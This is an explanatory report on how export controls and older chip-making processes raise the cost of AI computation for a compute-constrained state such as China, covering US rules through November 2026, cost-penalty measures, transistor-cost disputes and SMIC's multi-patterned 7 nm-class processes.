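# Forecasting frontier AI costs for a compute-constrained state

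## How AI chips are made, and what it means for a state to be short of them

Developers train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised processors that few companies can make. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading ones, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. Since October 2022 the United States has used that concentration to restrict China's access to both the chips and the machines. A state cut off in this way can still make AI chips, but only with older manufacturing processes, and each unit of computation costs it more.

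That extra cost may shrink with practice, because factories usually get better at a process the longer they run it. But it may also last, because an older process puts fewer transistors on each piece of silicon however well the factory runs it, and the leading producers keep improving too. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI trends, computation per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s. A state that halved its own cost of computation over the same period would still pay the same multiple of the leaders' cost.

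### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit it where the pattern allows. After dozens of rounds, the factory saws the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work.

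A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The length once matched a real feature on the chip but no longer does. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, liken the label to "4G" and "5G" in mobile networks. Transistor density still changes from node to node. In late 2023, TSMC's most advanced process, in the 3 nm class, fitted an estimated 216 million transistors on a square millimetre. The best Chinese process at that time was in the 7 nm class. SMIC, a Shanghai foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), had brought it to volume production that year, five years after TSMC reached the same class.

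Density matters because a designer cannot simply make the die bigger. A lithography machine exposes only a limited area at once, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. So a designer using an older node gets less computation from each die and needs more dies to make up the difference, which requires more power and more wiring between dies.

Much of the gap between nodes comes from the wavelength of light used to print the chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, compared with 193 nm for deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they can print much finer features in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A factory with only DUV machines can still reach the 7 nm class by printing the finest layers in several passes.

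The die does the arithmetic, but ordinary memory delivers data to it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual yardstick in this field, has one large die and five or six HBM stacks on a shared silicon base. Joining these parts is called packaging. A state with good dies but no HBM has no competitive product to sell. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI lists it as the most expensive component of an AI chip.

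The finished device, called an accelerator, is about the size of a long hardcover book and draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A server holds roughly four to eight accelerators, along with an ordinary processor, networking gear and cooling. The servers are kept in a data centre.

### Counting computation

The basic unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. An H100 is rated at about a million billion of these per second for 16-bit numbers. Since chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing rated speeds. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Each A100 is rated at a little under a third of an H100's speed, so the cluster came to about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

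The conversion is useful but rather crude. It relies on paper specifications, so it ignores memory speed and how much of the rated speed a real workload achieves. It also depends on the number format. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so a comparison at 16 bits overstates the performance in use of a chip that lacks the newer 8-bit or 4-bit formats.

Developers use computing power to train models and to serve them. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal parameters by running it over huge amounts of data, in one long job that occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. The cost of training does not depend on how many people later use the model, while every answer adds to the cost of serving. A chip shortage also affects them differently, because training needs a large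 block of connected chips at once, while serving can be spread over many sites.

In both, computation is the largest expense. Epoch AI put chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown. If the price of computation doubled, the cost of doing the same work at such a company would rise by more than half.

### Four channels of supply

A compute-constrained state is one whose supply of AI computation depends on what it can make, import, smuggle or rent, as well as its budget. Each of these channels has its own price.

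The first source of computing power is domestic production, which in China chiefly means Huawei's Ascend series. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips that the world's largest designers shipped in 2025. The second is permitted imports, which are chips weak enough, or politically acceptable enough, for the exporting government to license. The third is smuggling, either of whole accelerators or of parts such as dies and HBM. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing capacity, which implies a total of about two million. Because the range is so wide, every figure for China's total supply is uncertain. The fourth is renting chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and using them over the internet.

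Of the four channels, only domestic production gets cheaper as local factories gain practice. The more a state can obtain through the other three, the less its own manufacturing costs affect what its developers pay, so any cost forecast should start with the current state of the controls.

The evidence on chip-constrained states comes mainly from China. US rules also deny advanced chips to Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries, but none of those has a 7 nm foundry or an accelerator industry to study. China has both, and a large AI sector to buy the chips. Few other states could spend as much on learning to make them. In September 2023 the Chinese government reportedly planned a new $41 billion fund for domestic semiconductor firms, on top of tens of billions already spent. Even so, as Grunewald and Phenicie stress, China is trying to reproduce within one country a supply chain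 that elsewhere spans Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

### US controls since October 2022

The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. They banned exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, restricted Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries, and limited sales of chipmaking machines, components and design software. Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment in May 2023, and the Netherlands followed in June.

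In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened its rules on exporting advanced chips. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2023), China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the United States and its allies militarily. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Many in the industry later doubted that this requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

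In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added certain types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list, which made memory a bottleneck for Chinese accelerators as well as a cost.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025, shortly before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has official approval or other evidence rebuts the presumption.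 This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI dies abroad through a front company.

### Where sales of the H20 and H200 stand

Policy on finished chips has been much less steady. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the earlier US limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

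Licensed H20 sales produced little revenue to share. Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast that month, citing "geopolitical issues" (Fortune, 2025). By late October 2025 these sales had brought in about $50 million, while Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025).

The next chip at issue was the H200, which has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow its sale to China in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. These are a memory bandwidth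 of 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, the seller must certify that American customers will face no delay, and the seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. The last condition is a problem for the H20, which Nvidia made for China, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

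Far fewer chips were delivered than licensed. In July 2026 the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the obstacle was largely on the Chinese side. Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips and issues its own import licences. The first deliveries under those licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

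On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. Her statement covers both the H20 and the H200, which are Hopper chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

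Two days later the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they should not be counted as supply. Nvidia's revenue suggests a far smaller number. At $34,000 each, the H100's price at release, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 chips.

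Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $20 billion, many times what Nvidia booked in the quarter, so either most of them do not yet count as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the figure is right, the stock is equivalent to nearly a third of the computing capacity that Epoch AI's estimates imply for all of China at the end of 2025, and Beijing could release much of it by approving imports.

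### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent abroad the same chips it could not buy. This was because BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

That changed on 19 November, when a new rule on remote access through data centres in third countries took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, confirms the rule ("super intelligence" here means AI). The rule controls the supply of chips and does not ban renting as such. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go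 into a data centre that provides "significant" computation to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total.

That is about 760 H100s, or roughly a tenth of the cluster that trained GPT-4, so no Chinese developer could train a frontier model under the threshold. But the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently still serve models by renting smaller blocks of chips in several unconnected places. The rule also closes some other routes to chips by requiring licences to export advanced ones to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in qualifying transactions with American-owned companies.

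Data centres that already provided this much computation to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. It is therefore still unclear how much rented capacity Chinese developers will lose. They will have to replace what they lose through the remaining channels, and because Nvidia's licensed shipments have stopped, more of the replacement will have to come from Chinese factories at Chinese costs.

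## What a cost penalty is and how to measure it

A cost penalty is the constrained state's cost for a given amount of computation divided by the frontier producer's cost for the same amount, so a penalty of 3 means the state pays three times as much. The penalty for a chip from a Chinese factory depends on which costs are included. People who say that older chips cost more may mean any of five costs, and older chips are usually cheaper on one of them.

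### Five costs

A processed wafer usually costs less on an older node, because newer processes need more steps and more expensive machines. TSMC reportedly charges up to $30,000 for a wafer on its 2 nm process and may charge $45,000 on the next one, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. One estimate for a 7 nm wafer in 2020 was about $9,300. A state without EUV machines loses part of this saving because it has to print the finest layers in several passes.

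The cost of a working die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working dies on it. If a $10,000 wafer has room for 60 large dies, each working die costs $167 if they all work and $333 if half do.

For someone buying accelerators, price per unit of peak speed is more informative, and newer chips are much cheaper by that measure. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at release as the P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it performs 17 times as much computation per dollar.

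The fourth cost is that of useful computation over the machine's life. It adds electricity and hosting, and counts the work the chip actually does instead of its theoretical peak speed. Useful computation and peak speed can diverge quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

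Finally, there is the price buyers pay when chips are scarce. Fortune (2026) explains that the shortage raises AI chip prices, and manufacturers then divert shared production lines to AI chips, which makes other chips scarce too. Even American companies cannot get all the chips they want, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In a constrained state, this price can rise even if no factory has become less efficient. If the government holds the price down, buyers wait in a queue instead, and the price does not reflect the shortage.

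### The cost of useful computation

For a developer that owns its chips, the fourth cost is the most relevant one:

Lifetime cost per useful FLOP = (purchase price + energy and hosting over the chip's life) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time in use)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves. The process node affects some of these terms much more than others.

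| Term | Dependence on the process node |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | Partial: the node affects the die, but much less the memory, packaging and seller's margin |
| Energy | Strong for arithmetic, weak for moving data |
| Hosting | Indirect, through power draw and the number of servers |
| Peak speed | Strong, though chip design and number format also matter |
| Utilisation | Indirect: memory bandwidth, networking and software matter most |
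| Time in use | None directly: it depends on wear and on when better chips arrive |

The split in the energy row comes from *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, which compares measurements from two nodes, the older one at 45 nm. Arithmetic took 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy on the newer node. The energy needed to drive a signal along a wire fell by less than half, and the energy needed to reach external memory over a conventional interface did not change. An old node is therefore a smaller handicap for work that mostly moves data.

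The cost penalty also depends on whether the constrained state's chips are expensive or slow. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the hardware and energy cost of training. Accelerators account for 44% on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. If a state's accelerators match the leaders' but cost twice as much, its total rises by 44%. If they cost the same and draw the same power but run at half the speed, the state needs twice as much hardware and energy, so its total doubles.

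The state has more control over time in use than over any other term. Epoch AI found that leading chips are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Cloud companies have typically assumed a life of about six years for their chips and servers, but Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University told SpaceDaily that this is hard to sustain, given wear and obsolescence. A state that cannot buy replacements has good reason to keep old chips running. Doubling their working life halves the purchase cost per unit of computation, though the state must keep paying for electricity.

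ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* has most of the numbers needed to apply the formula. It compares two 400-megawatt data centres over three years, an American one with Nvidia's GB200 racks and a Chinese one with Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems. A CloudMatrix costs about $8 million, against $2.6 million for the Nvidia rack, and has nearly double the peak speed, so the penalty per unit of peak speed is at least 1.5. ChinaTalk then estimates usable speed from memory bandwidth, which the Huawei system has plenty of, and this puts the hardware penalty at 1.44. With construction, electricity and staff included, the American centre costs about $10.4 billion and the Chinese one $6.9 billion. The Chinese centre does roughly half as much work, so the overall penalty is 1.3.

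The last figure is probably too low, because it spreads the full cost of the building over only three years of use, and construction is cheaper in China. But hardware prices could change the figure much more. One reader of the article objected that the American total scales to $26 billion per gigawatt, whereas Nvidia's Jensen Huang speaks of $40 billion to $60 billion. At $40 billion, with the Chinese costs unchanged, the American centre would cost more per unit of useful work. Much of that would be Nvidia's profit margin, which American developers pay but which doesn't measure how efficiently either country makes chips.

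Electricity is only about 5% of the total cost in both countries, so China's cheaper power does little to offset expensive hardware. Having enough power to run less efficient chips may still be valuable.

### Same-node and frontier penalties

The formula gives a cost for each side, but the penalty also depends on which of the leader's chips is used for comparison. The same-node penalty compares producers making chips of the same density, so it measures how well the constrained state runs its process. The frontier penalty compares the best chip available to each side at a given date, which is closer to the penalty a developer competing at the frontier faces.

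The two can move in opposite directions. In the made-up example below, the state is held at 7 nm and cuts its cost by 40% in five years. The leader's 7 nm process is already mature, so its cost stays the same, but the computation per dollar of the leader's best chips doubles every two and a half years, which is the long-run rate.

| Cost of one unit of computation | Start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
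| State's 7 nm chip | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Leader's 7 nm chip | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Leader's best chip | $0.50 | $0.125 |
| Same-node penalty | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Frontier penalty | 4.0 | 9.6 |

The state has nearly caught up at 7 nm, yet its frontier penalty has more than doubled. To keep that penalty at 4, it would have had to cut its cost to $0.50, half of what the leader pays at 7 nm, and better yields alone could hardly achieve that. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of chips sold has recently grown faster than in the example, by about 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the frontier penalty in the example would reach almost 18.

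The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the state's chip designs fixed. The leader's progress comes from architecture and lower-precision arithmetic as well as density, and a state held at 7 nm can adopt better designs too. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, tries to isolate the node's contribution. In its analysis, moving a chip of fixed size from 12 nm to 3 nm makes its arithmetic 14.5 times faster. But arithmetic accounts for only 64% of a language model's running time, and most of the rest is spent waiting for memory, which the new node does not speed up. The model therefore runs only 2.9 times faster overall, and moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes it 1.45 times faster.

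The same article lists a 3 nm wafer at 55% more than a 7 nm wafer. If yields are equal, the 3 nm die delivers slightly less language-model performance per dollar of silicon. It can still be the better buy because a developer needs fewer dies for the same work, and therefore less memory, packaging and networking.

How far design can make up for an old node is harder to say. A specialised 12 nm chip that exists only in simulation outperformed the H100 by an average factor of 1.4 in inference and 1.1 in training on a standard set of tests. However, it lost to the H100 at training BERT, the test most like training a modern language model.

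### The 2020 model by Khan and Mann

The best-known public attempt to estimate these costs is Saif Khan and Alexander Mann's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They estimated what TSMC charged in 2020 for a wafer, and for a large chip, on several nodes. At 16/12 nm, a wafer cost $3,984 and the chip $331. At 7 nm, the wafer cost $9,346 and the chip $233, and at 5 nm, the wafer cost $16,988 and the chip $238.

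The 5 nm wafer was 82% more expensive, but the chip cost nearly the same because each wafer produced more chips. Dividing the model's wafer price by its chip price gives about 71 chips per wafer at 5 nm and 40 at 7 nm. The "chip" must be a fixed amount of circuitry, which takes up less silicon on the newer node. It measures about 600 square millimetres at 5 nm but would need over 1,000 at 7 nm. That is more than a lithography machine can expose at once, so a real designer would have to split the chip between two dies and pay to join them, a cost the model's prices leave out.

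Running costs differ even when production costs do not, because smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. A chip made with TSMC's 5 nm process uses 30% less power than a 7 nm chip with the same performance, so the 7 nm chip uses about 43% more. Khan and Mann concluded that energy costs make older chips unaffordable. CSET summarises the overall cost of using older chips as at least ten times that of using state-of-the-art chips. The comparison assumed that a chip works for three years.

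That tenfold figure does not apply to a state held at 7 nm. In a companion brief, CSET defines "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or below, which includes 7 nm, so the penalty applies to much older chips. Using 7 nm chips instead of 5 nm chips raises total costs only modestly through energy use. If electricity is 9% of the leader's costs, using 43% more of it adds about 4% to the total.

Energy looks much more important when compared with the cost of a bare die than with the price of a finished accelerator. An accelerator drawing 1,000 watts continuously for three years uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2,400 of electricity at American industrial prices. That is ten times the price of a $238 die, but only 7% of the price of an H100 at release.

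The production figures have problems too. Scotten Jones, whose company sells rival cost models, found in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that the estimates were not wildly wrong, but were too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm. Khan and Mann assumed that equipment loses about 25% of its remaining value each year and that this depreciation makes up the same share of the wafer price on every node. But TSMC writes off equipment in equal yearly amounts over five years and facilities over ten, and its margins vary from node to node.

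The result depends heavily on the method of depreciation. By the start of 2020 the model had written off about a third of the investment in 7 nm and none of that in 5 nm, so the 7 nm wafer looked cheap largely because its machines were older. The original investment per wafer was only 17% higher at 5 nm. With equal yearly write-offs and everything else unchanged, the 7 nm chip is about 50% more expensive than the 5 nm one. This correction is rough, since Jones also doubts the investment figures, but it is relevant to a constrained state, which has to equip new 7 nm factories at today's prices and cannot count on machines that are already paid for.

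### Do transistors still get cheaper?

Behind these estimates is a broader dispute about whether newer nodes still make transistors cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm starts from an identity that both sides can accept. In Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, it reads:

Cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

For decades, each new node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of wafer barely rose over the long run, partly because the industry kept moving to larger wafers. With a new node every two or three years, the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002, and processing costs have climbed since.

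People disagree about whether wafer costs have risen fast enough to cancel the gain in transistor density. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nm. He now cites a 2023 presentation in which Google's Milind Shah said that the old 30% saving per generation "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah's chart shows the cost of 100 million transistors as flat or even rising.

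Intel told its investors the opposite in 2015. By its figures, processing cost per unit area rose 2.5-fold between 130 nm and 14 nm, but area per transistor fell to 4%, so cost per transistor fell to 11% of its earlier level. Flamm is a little suspicious of these numbers because area per transistor falls at exactly the same rate over five generations, which looks more like a trend line than factory data.

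Some of the disagreement is about which costs to include. Flamm suggests that the charts showing rising costs include the cost of designing a chip and making its masks (the stencils for lithography), which a factory's own figures leave out. An advanced system chip cost under $30 million to design at 90 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm. Spread over five million chips, $270 million is $54 each, but over 100,000 chips it is $2,700 each. A new node may therefore be uneconomic for a state with a small market even when it is economic for a company with worldwide sales. The type of circuit also matters. Or-Bach notes that on-chip memory cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, although logic has kept shrinking.

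More recent estimates do not settle the matter. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost per transistor fell by 16% from 7 nm to 5 nm and by only 4% from 5 nm to 3 nm, but its own figures for wafer price and transistor area imply a much steeper fall. At the newest nodes, the cost may be rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and will cost around $11 at 1.6 nm. These estimates come from a proprietary model, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

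| Estimate | Cost of a 7 nm transistor relative to a newer one |
|---|---|
| CSET's 2020 model | 0.98 times 5 nm |
| The same model with equal yearly write-offs | About 1.5 times 5 nm |
| *Defying Moore* | 1.2 times both 5 nm and 3 nm |
| Shah, as reported by Or-Bach | About equal, or lower |
| Bajarin, if 7 nm and 5 nm cost about the same | About half of 1.6 nm |

If Shah is right, moving beyond 7 nm has not made the leaders' transistors cheaper. A state that ran a 7 nm process as efficiently as TSMC would then pay no more per transistor than the leaders do, and its penalty would come from using more power and needing more dies, memory and networking for the same work. If Bajarin is right, the state's transistors would even be cheaper than the leaders' newest ones. The other estimates add a limited silicon penalty. Accelerators make up 44% of training costs, so even if the die were the whole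 price of an accelerator, transistors costing 20% to 50% more would raise the total by 9% to 22%.

All of this assumes that the state can match TSMC at 7 nm, which is a much bigger assumption than any in the table. If only a third of its large dies work, each working die costs three times as much as it would if they all worked.

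## Making dense chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography

SMIC makes China's densest chips by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer through several rounds of deep ultraviolet lithography, deposition and etching. Each extra round adds expense, takes time and risks ruining the wafer. TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm-class chips this way, so the method can work. How long it keeps SMIC's costs above TSMC's depends on which extra costs come from inexperience and which are inherent to the method.

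### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

Chipmakers describe the fineness of a layer by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, gives the limit for a single exposure as Rayleigh's equation:

Resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Resolution here means half the pitch. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k1 depends on the light-sensitive coating and various optical techniques. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Since k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, the finest possible pitch is about 72 nm, and factories usually go no finer than about 80 nm. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip need a pitch of 40 nm or less.

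The simplest remedy is to print twice. In "litho-etch-litho-etch" patterning, which SemiWiki calls the most basic form of the technique, the factory prints and etches one set of lines, then puts a second set in the gaps. Two sets that each repeat every 80 nm combine into one that repeats every 40 nm. The two sets are difficult to align. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm off, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm.

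Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure:

1. The factory prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a temporary material. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the whole surface.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the side walls of the mandrels. The remaining strips are called spacers.
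4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.

The thickness of the film now sets the distance between lines, and factories can control thickness far better than they can align two exposures.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer steps twice to divide the pitch by four. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a sequence that starts from a single DUV exposure at a 90 nm pitch. The researchers transferred the lines to a mandrel, deposited silicon dioxide, etched it, removed the mandrel and cleaned the wafer. They then deposited, etched and removed material again, and transferred the result into silicon nitride and finally into the silicon. The process took about ten steps after the exposure and produced lines at a 22.5 nm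 pitch.

### Where the extra work accumulates

Spacers run all the way round a mandrel, so the parallel lines they form are joined in closed loops. The factory has to cut these loops wherever the lines will carry current, as Fred Chen explains in *SAQP cost reduction*, and the cuts need their own masks and exposures. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, an analysis of a SMIC patent application, Chen counts one mask for the starting lines of a quadruple-patterned layer and up to four more for the cuts. EUV needs many fewer masks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, the critical metal layers at 7 nm each need three DUV exposures or one EUV exposure.

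Cutting also brings back the alignment problem, because each cut must sever one line without touching its neighbour. Quadruple patterning produces gaps of three independent widths, which, according to *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology*, depend on the original exposure, two rounds of etching and two depositions. A small error in any of these steps makes the gaps uneven, a fault known as pitch walking.

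A wafer that goes through more steps spends longer in the factory, so engineers wait longer to find out whether a process change has worked. A layer with three exposures also needs about three times as much time on a lithography scanner as a layer with one. TSMC can buy more scanners, but SMIC often can't, because the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship two of its better DUV models to China from the start of 2024, as Asia Times reported. Each extra exposure at SMIC therefore uses scanner time that could have gone to another wafer.

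Chipmakers that use EUV still sometimes need multi-patterning. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes an Intel scheme for very fine metal lines that takes three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. But leading chipmakers start to need multi-patterning at finer pitches than SMIC does.

### SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes

SMIC has made three generations of 7 nm-class chips, which outsiders call N+1, N+2 and N+3. The teardown company TechInsights found an N+2 chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. Rumours of a 5 nm successor followed. In mid-2025 the rumours were about a Huawei laptop, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that the laptop's chip was still made with N+2.

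SMIC's N+3 process appeared in the Kirin 9030, a phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm process, much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC runs N+3 on equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

The most detailed public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown published in June. They cut thin slices in two perpendicular directions through the logic and memory of a Kirin 9030 Pro and photographed them with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a late version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

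| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Patterning that fits this pitch | Quadruple | Double |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The density figure is calculated from the sizes of two common circuit cells, a simple logic gate and a storage element, weighted 60 to 40. It therefore describes the process at its densest, and a whole chip will have a lower average density. SemiAnalysis also warns that the smallest dimensions come from only a few cuts. Still, exceeding N6's density by 5% without EUV is impressive, and N+3 is a clear improvement over N+2, on which the same cell takes about 22% more area.

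The 32.5 nm pitch made the headline because it is tighter than the 36 nm that Intel ships on its newest process, 18A, but it is a poor guide to which process is better. It measures the lowest metal layer, which only connects transistors within a cell, and Intel can use a looser pitch there because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. SMIC got its density by tightening this layer and by shrinking the cell in other ways, such as placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor.

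N+3 is still the process in use. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi, October 2026) reports that Huawei's next phone chip bonds a die made on N+3 to one made on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing both processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction.

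However, the Kirin 9030 is a phone chip of about 140 mm², and an AI die can be several times larger. TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because too few of the large dies would work. This forecast is based on the newness of the process and the limits of DUV, and production experience could prove it wrong.

### Similar density, different cost and efficiency

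The higher cost of N+3 follows fairly directly from the table. At a 40 nm pitch, SMIC could start its lowest metal layer from lines 80 nm apart and double them once. At 32.5 nm, it has to start from lines 130 nm apart and double them twice, which requires extra deposition, etching and cutting. The next two metal layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning can go. A teardown cannot show how much these steps cost or what the yield is, since it starts from a chip that worked.

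Efficiency is harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis reports that one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to both Apple's better core designs and its use of a much newer TSMC process. Apple's M1 from 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, might be a fairer comparison. It is 57% faster than Huawei's core at similar power, but this difference also reflects both design and manufacturing.

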